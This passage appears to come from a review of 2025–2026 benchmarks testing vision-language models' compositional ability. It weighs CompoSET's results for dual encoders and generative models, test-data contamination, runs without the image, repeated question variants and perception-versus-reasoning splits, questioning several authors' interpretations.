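| change the number of objects | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| remove an object | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| change where an object is | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The low scores for removed objects may have more to do with language than with vision. The longer captions mention the missing object in a phrase such as "but no glass bottle of water". A model that ignores the word "no" will match both captions with the image that contains the bottle.

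### Was earlier progress an artefact?

Delisle and Perona conclude that dual encoders' recent gains in compositional ability are probably an artefact of benchmark design. They think models did well on earlier tests by using overall differences between the two images, and fail when those differences are gone. The best evidence is that the same SigLIP 2 model scores 49.5% on BiVLC instead of 13.9%.

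However, every model also scored below chance on Winoground, where nearly all the pixels differ, so large differences between images are not enough to produce a high score. BiVLC also uses different kinds of edit from CompoSET, and its images contain fewer objects. An object detector found an average of 6 objects in BiVLC's images and 21 in CompoSET's, excluding people. A cleaner experiment would keep CompoSET's captions and replace each edited image with a newly drawn scene that fits the same caption. If scores then rose sharply, the overall differences between images would be the likely cause.

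Another explanation is that small visual changes barely affect the encoders' output. CLIP's vectors for the two images in a CompoSET pair have an average cosine similarity of 0.986, where 1 means they point in the same direction. A model could encode the captions perfectly and still fail if its image vectors hardly change when a tin turns from red to blue. This would explain the low scores for changes of shape or transparency, where the model often only has to detect a new property, not work out which object has it.

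All 22 models did worse on colour swaps than on single colour changes, by between 16 and 36 points. Poor vision cannot easily explain this gap, because a swap alters two objects and so should be at least as visible as a change to one. With a single change, a model can look for a colour that appears in only one caption, but after a swap both captions contain both colours, so it has to match each colour to its object. The gap is therefore good evidence that the models fail to connect properties with objects.

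Delisle and Perona go further and interpret swap scores far below 16.7% as a systematic preference for the wrong pairing, but a model that ignores which colour belongs to which object would also score close to zero. GroupMatch could separate the two cases, because it would give a model that ignores the pairing about 50% and a model that prefers the wrong pairing less than 50%.

Differences between the two directions of the test also suggest that a model's general bias toward one caption or image affects its results. On CompoSET, all 22 models did better on text-to-image than on image-to-text, the reverse of the pattern on Winoground. This makes sense if models have little bias between two nearly identical images but can still be biased toward one caption. On What's Up, which tests spatial words, CLIP mostly chose "on" over "under" whatever the image showed, so it was right 92% of the time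 when the answer was "on" but only 22% of the time when it was "under".

The evidence on training with altered captions is also mixed. Delisle and Perona say that its benefits do not carry over to CompoSET, because NegCLIP scored 7.0%, while a different, larger-scale CLIP model scored 7.8%. But NegCLIP was fine-tuned from CLIP B/32, which scored 4.4%, so it improved on its starting point by 2.6 points, though it remained far below chance.

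The problem might also be that the two encoders represent the same information in incompatible ways. Each could record which object is red, but comparing their vectors would not reveal a match. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) distinguishes behavior across the encoders from behavior within each one in its title.

CompoSET shows that current dual encoders often cannot match small differences between images to small differences between captions. It doesn't show that all their earlier gains were artificial.

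### Generative models on CompoSET

Delisle and Perona report results for generative models separately, because these models need different scoring and were tested on only 200 of the examples. For three open models, they measured the probability each model assigned to each caption given each image. They asked three commercial models to choose between two captions or two images. All figures are percentages.

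| Model | Image-to-text | Text-to-image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 47.0 | 42.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.5 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| BLIP-2 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 30.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 36.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Qwen2-VL's text-to-image score is nearly zero partly because some images make both captions more probable, so its group score is a poor measure of the model's visual perception.

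The commercial models had a different problem, as the order of the options affected their choices. Gemini chose the right image 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30.0% when it came second. Delisle and Perona asked every question in both orders and averaged the results.

These models make four separate choices instead of producing four scores, so the usual chance level does not apply to them. Four independent guesses would all be right 6.25% of the time. Gemini's 12% and Haiku's 13% may therefore be better than guessing.

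Sonnet's 42.5% is about three times the best dual encoder's score, so a model can detect many of these edits. Sonnet wrote the benchmark's captions, which may have given it a small advantage. Stronger models than these are now available, but dual encoders remain useful for searching large collections because they can encode each image once, as a vector that is stored and reused. A generative model would have to compare the candidates again for every search.

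### Recognising parts and combining them

A wrong match on CompoSET can come from poor recognition or from a failure to combine what the model recognised. Two other benchmarks from 2026 are designed to separate these causes, though both alter only the captions.

*Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) generates two versions of the same combination of objects. One might show a monitor to the left of a bicycle on a plain white background, and the other the same arrangement in a photography studio. Stable Diffusion generates the images, then an object detector and a vision-language model check them. The benchmark has about 175,000 images, and both versions passed the checks for 39,234 combinations.

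Auto-Comp has two kinds of test. In the swap test for colours, the wrong captions exchange the colours of the objects. In the confusion test, they can also repeat an object or a colour. For a red cube and a blue sphere, one wrong caption would be "a red cube and a red sphere". Red, a cube and a sphere are all in the image, so a model that only checks for these will not reject it. With N objects, the number of wrong captions is

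N²ᴺ − 1

That makes 15 for two objects and 728 for three, so even a model that was guessing would score lower on the confusion test than on the swap test.

Sbrolli and colleagues tested 20 dual encoders from the CLIP and SigLIP families and found failures in all of them, especially when objects and colours were repeated. Realistic scenes made spatial relations easier but made it harder to match colours with objects. The researchers attribute the difficulty with colours to visual clutter. The captions also change between the two versions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the picture from that of the wording.

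The automatic checks limit what the benchmark covers. Sbrolli and colleagues started with 100,000 combinations of three coloured objects, but only about 3,000 of the plain images passed. The remaining combinations are ones the image generator could draw and the checking model could recognise, so they may be easier than average.

In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) test one element of a caption at a time. Their benchmark, SCoDA, uses photographs with scene graphs. If a caption describes a dark brown sofa in a living room, a model first compares "There is a sofa in the image" with "There is a chair in the image" to test the sofa alone. It then compares the full caption with a version in which "chair" replaces "sofa".

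Recognition is the share of elements that the model gets right in the short captions. The integration gap is the proportion of this accuracy that it loses in the full captions:

gap = 1 − (accuracy with full captions / accuracy with short captions)

The table shows some of the 15 models, with figures in percent. NegCLIP, CE-CLIP, MACCO and CLIC are versions of CLIP B/32 with extra training meant to improve composition.

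| Model | Recognition | Integration gap | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 69.5 | 2.3 | 81.0 |
| NegCLIP | 72.8 | 3.0 | 85.0 |
| CE-CLIP | 72.6 | 3.7 | 87.0 |
| MACCO | 70.8 | 0.4 | 84.7 |
| CLIC | 70.8 | −0.8 | 84.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.1 | 1.8 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.8 | 0.2 | 94.7 |

NegCLIP and MACCO made similar gains on SugarCrepe for different reasons. NegCLIP improved mostly at recognising single elements, while MACCO lost less accuracy between single elements and full captions. NegCLIP's accuracy dropped more than CLIP's between the two, but its accuracy with full captions still works out higher, at about 71% compared with 68%.

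For all these models, recognition caused many more errors than integration. CLIP got 30.5% of the single elements wrong, and testing it on full captions raised the error rate by less than two points. This makes poor recognition a more plausible explanation for many of the single-change failures on CompoSET. It is weak evidence about the swaps, because SCoDA replaces an element with something new and never exchanges properties between two objects.

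Gandhi and colleagues also measured how models perform as captions get longer. Models became worse at spotting a wrong property mainly when the caption contained more properties, while adding objects or relations had little effect. Likewise, they became worse at spotting a wrong object mainly when the caption contained more objects. Adding elements of the same type also brought the dual encoders' text vectors for the right and wrong captions closer together, so part of the difficulty may arise before the model compares the caption with the image. Generative models handled many objects better, but additional properties still lowered their accuracy.

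## Testing general-purpose vision-language models

CoGenT's training images were all generated for the benchmark, so a model trained on its condition A is known never to have seen a red cube. Nobody can be sure which combinations a generative model trained on much of the web has seen, so one that a tester considers new may be familiar to the model. The model may even have trained on the test questions. As with earlier models, it is also hard to tell whether a wrong answer comes from perception or reasoning.

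Researchers have responded by making new images, asking each question repeatedly and in several versions, removing the image, or replacing it with a written description of the scene.

### Test questions in the training data

Makers of early benchmarks usually kept the test answers secret. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, this was no longer enough once training data became web-scale and opaque. Researchers now look afterwards for signs that test data leaked into the training data, or keep adding new questions, as in *MMBench-Live* (2026).

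In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained two open models on the test questions of MMStar to see how a leak affects the scores. They then altered the images so that a different option became correct. For instance, a speed limit sign might change from 35 to 45. GPT-4o described each new scene, an image generator drew it using the outlines of the original, and people removed pictures that did not clearly fit the new answer. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B in percent.

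| Training on the test questions | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| none | 62.0 | 78.2 |
| one pass, small set of added weights | 78.4 | 71.3 |
| three passes, small set of added weights | 96.0 | 63.6 |
| three passes, whole language model | 99.0 | 56.0 |

The leak raised the score on the original images by up to 37 points and lowered it on the altered images by up to 22.

Park and colleagues suspect a leak if a model does worse on the altered images than on the originals. This rule could miss a mild leak. The clean model scored 16 points higher on the altered images, so a model that gained only ten points on the originals from memorised questions might still do better on the altered ones. The experiment also tested a severe leak, in which every test question appeared at the end of training. A question that occurs once on the web probably has a much smaller effect.

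Removing the image does not reliably detect memorised questions. After three passes of ordinary fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 37.8% to 50.7% with the original images but fell from 19.4% to 8.7% without images.

### Running the test without the image

Runs without the image are more useful for finding questions that a model can answer from general knowledge. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a knowledge-intensive benchmark, without the images. Training a text-only model on the other test questions barely helped, so most of these answers probably came from knowledge rather than patterns in the benchmark. CLEVR avoids this problem because its objects are random, although its question-only baseline still used clues in the wording.

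Scores on some recent benchmarks depend heavily on the images. In *HumanVQA* (2026), GPT-6 Luna scored 88.4% with the images and 54.3% without them. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models lost 34–61 points on the benchmark's basic questions without the images.

Other figures look more alarming than they are. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models gave a correct answer without the image to 46.1% of 4,751 questions. But five models have five chances to be lucky. If each guessed independently on a question with four options, the chance that at least one would be right is

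1 − (3/4)⁵ = 76%

The accuracy gained from the image is more informative. It ranged from about 1 point on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, to 77 points on DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about documents.

In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models and GPT-5 nano on MMStar's 1,500 questions, with and without images. The models' average accuracy was the same both times on 20.2% of the questions. To correct for luck, they estimated how often this would happen by chance by shuffling the no-image results among the questions 999 times. On average, 17.0% of the questions then showed no gain.

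The remaining 3.2 points are statistically significant but small, which suggests that MMStar's designers removed most of the questions that don't need an image. Most of the 303 questions that make up the 20.2% are hard. All three models got 164 of them wrong both times, and only 26 were answered correctly by all three without the image. The excess was largest in mathematics and science, where knowledge can most easily replace the image.

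A low score without the image can be misleading too, because removing the image may change how a model behaves. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA scored 94% on 300 yes/no questions with the full images and 50% without them. In the second case, it answered "no" to every question, so the 50% doesn't show whether the questions contained clues. Without images, GPT-5 nano gave no readable option for 67.5% of the MMStar questions. Hiding only part of the image may change a model's behavior less. LLaVA still scored 88% with parts of the images blacked out and 78% with larger parts blacked out.

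### Repeated and varied questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. The benchmark has 544 questions covering 20 basic skills, and 58% of the questions include an image. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. The variants change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of the image, but require the same skill. The correct answer may change too.

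Each model answers every question six times. If it is right c times, the chance that four attempts chosen at random from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score, which is the chance that all 16 chosen attempts are right. Suppose a model is always right on three questions and right five times out of six on the fourth. Its ordinary accuracy is 23/24, or 96%, but the family's score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%.

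The table gives results in percent for eight of the 18 models, at their highest tested reasoning effort. The last two columns show the family score for two groups of skills.

| Model | One attempt | Family score | Maths and symbols | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
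| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 92.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 25.6 | 30.0 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | 46.5 | 4.1 |

The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on one attempt, but their family scores averaged 86%. Some drop is inevitable because the family score requires 16 correct answers in a row. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, the family score would be 61%. The best models scored higher because their errors were concentrated on a few questions.

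When the top 12 models made errors in a family, the errors were limited to one of its four questions in 61–85% of cases. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models usually have the skill but apply it inconsistently. However, the models often failed on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same variant. The 18 models got 78 of 108 attempts at it wrong, but made only 11 errors on the other three questions combined. That variant may be harder, but people answered only the original questions, so it's unclear whether they would have found it harder too.

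People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody measured how consistent they were across repeats and variants.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a small panel of models had failed, so the questions don't represent everyday use. None of the 18 models in the main results was on that panel, which makes the comparison fairer than SpuriVerse's treatment of GPT-4o. However, newer models from the same companies as the panel models may share some of their weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues have published only about a fifth of the questions to limit future leaks.

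Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, assigned the causes, and Gemini 4 Carbon chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

More reasoning did little to improve perception. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

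A smaller group, 8% of the wrong answers, looks like shortcut learning. In these, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the standard solution to a well-known riddle even though an important condition was different.

### Testing perception and reasoning on the same question

Kelly and colleagues inferred the causes of errors from the models' responses. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, instead tested perception and reasoning separately. They gave each model three tasks for every question:

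- Extract: look at the image and write down the facts needed to answer the question.
- Solve: work out the answer from the correct facts, without the image.
- Direct: answer the question from the image.

Suppose a chart has bars of 37 and 52, and the question asks for their sum. A model passes Extract if it writes down 37 and 52, and passes Solve if it adds them to get 89. If it passes both but gets the original question wrong, Wang and colleagues call this a composition failure.

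The questions in this September 2026 study come from the tables behind published charts and from CLEVR scenes. Each question involves comparing, adding or subtracting two numbers, which for CLEVR are counts of objects. The table shows the accuracy of untuned models in percent, followed by the share of Direct errors that were composition failures.

| Questions and model | Extract | Solve | Direct | Share of errors |
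|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.1 | 86.8 | 63.5 | 40.2 |
| Charts, Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 99.5 | 65.6 | 72.4 |
| Charts, Molmo2-O-7B | 75.5 | 94.3 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Charts, InternVL3.5-8B | 90.3 | 97.6 | 66.6 | 75.6 |
| Charts, MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 77.2 | 98.1 | 61.6 | 56.5 |
| CLEVR, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3 | 94.5 | 37.5 | 46.1 |
| CLEVR, Molmo2-O-7B | 20.9 | 99.0 | 32.4 | 17.7 |

On CLEVR, the difficulty was in counting rather than arithmetic. Molmo2 got both counts right for only 21% of the questions, but it answered 32% correctly because some answers, such as comparisons, can be right even when the counts are wrong.

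Counting errors don't explain all the failures on Direct. On the CLEVR questions where a model passed both Extract and Solve, Qwen2.5 still failed Direct 54% of the time and Molmo2 58%.

These failures could have causes other than an inability to combine perception and reasoning. In Extract, a model can write down the facts, whereas in Direct it is asked to answer without written reasoning. On one set of chart questions that needed several calculations, Qwen3.5 wrote brief calculations even in Direct, and it had no composition failures on the 100 questions where it passed both other tests. A model's counts might also change with the prompt. If it counts correctly in Extract but miscounts in Direct, its perception error looks like a composition failure. Asking for the counts several times, with different wording, would show how often this happens.

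After one pass through 158,226 similar training questions, Qwen2.5's Direct accuracy on CLEVR rose from 37.5% to 93.7% when it was trained to give only the answer, and to 95.4% when it was trained to write the counts first. These are in-distribution scores, so they are not evidence of compositional generalisation.

The generated questions also seem to exaggerate how common composition failures are. On 443 chart questions written by people, such failures made up 23.0% of Qwen2.5's errors and 13.3% of Molmo2's.

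Prompting a model to reason step by step does not always help. On the original ChartQA benchmark, it lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy from 86.7% to 78.6%. A misleading description can also reduce accuracy. In *Beyond Correct Answers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a hint that swapped the two objects in a spatial question lowered a Qwen3 model's accuracy by 5.7 points.

### Showing a scene in pieces

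Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, tested whether models can answer questions about a scene when they receive its parts separately. The researchers took 93 pictures, already split into layers, from another dataset. One layer contains the background and each of the others contains a single object in its original position, so stacking the layers reproduces the picture. People wrote 300 questions and marked the smallest set of layers needed to answer each one.

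The table shows accuracy in percent for 11 open models and two commercial ones, also from September 2026.

| What the model receives | Open models, average | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole image | 60.4 | 69.3 | 86.2 |
| whole image, with the question in fragments | 56.3 | 69.4 | 85.8 |
| all layers at once | 41.7 | 64.2 | 85.0 |
| one layer at a time | 31.6 | 62.1 | 83.6 |
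| one layer at a time, then the whole image | 65.9 | 68.9 | 86.0 |
| only the necessary layers | 45.5 | 63.4 | 83.3 |

Splitting the image into layers lowered the open models' average accuracy by 19 points, even when they received all the layers at once, while splitting the question lowered it by only 4. Teja and colleagues conclude that vision-language models need to see the whole scene, but this depends heavily on the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost only about one point when given all the layers at once.

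The open models did worse with only the necessary layers than with the whole image, although a person could have answered from those layers. The missing background may have provided useful context, or the models may not be used to seeing objects cut out of their surroundings. Teja and colleagues argue against the second explanation, because adding all the layers to the whole image lowered average accuracy by less than two points. But a model in that condition could have ignored the layers and used the whole image.

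When the models had both the whole image and the layers, they also had to name the layers that supported their answer. The open models got both the answer and the exact set of layers right for 9.0% of the questions. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so for 47.4%, although it answered 88.3% correctly. The measure is strict because naming one extra layer counts as a failure.

### Training two skills and testing them together

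Researchers who can't inspect a model's original training data can still control what it learns afterwards. In *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on two skills and tested whether they could combine them. One task was to add up the areas of shapes with labelled dimensions, and the other was to find the shape on a grid closest to a given one. In the combined test, models had to find the total area of a shape and its nearest neighbour. Every task also had a version that described the scene in words.

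The study compared two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is right. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL on the combined test.

| Training on the separate skills | Text, 3B | Text, 7B | Images, 3B | Images, 7B |
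|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 49.4 | 46.4 | 5.8 | 13.0 |
| supervised fine-tuning | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| reinforcement learning | 93.0 | 81.2 | 17.4 | 31.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the models worse at the combined test, even though they became almost perfect at the separate skills in text. Perhaps they had learned to reproduce one of the two worked solutions regardless of the question. Reinforcement learning carried over well to combined questions in text but much less well to those with images.

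Errors in the separate skills explain only part of this weakness. After reinforcement learning with images, the 7B model scored 74.6% on areas and 83.2% on positions. If the errors were independent and combining the skills added no difficulty, it would have scored about 62% (0.746 × 0.832) on the combined test, but it scored half that. However, the combined images could be larger and contained both a grid and dimensions, so they may also have been harder to read.

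Li and colleagues raised the 7B model's score on the combined test from 31.2% to 52.8% by making it describe the image before reasoning and rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Descriptions alone lowered the score to 28.0%, while the extra rewards alone raised it to 39.6%.

Skills learned from text hardly carried over to images. After supervised fine-tuning on text, the 7B model solved 99.8% of the grid problems presented in words but only 4.2% of the same kind of problem presented in pictures. Reinforcement learning on text raised the picture score only to 5.2%. These results are for small models from 2025, and Li and colleagues did not test whether larger ones have the same difficulty.
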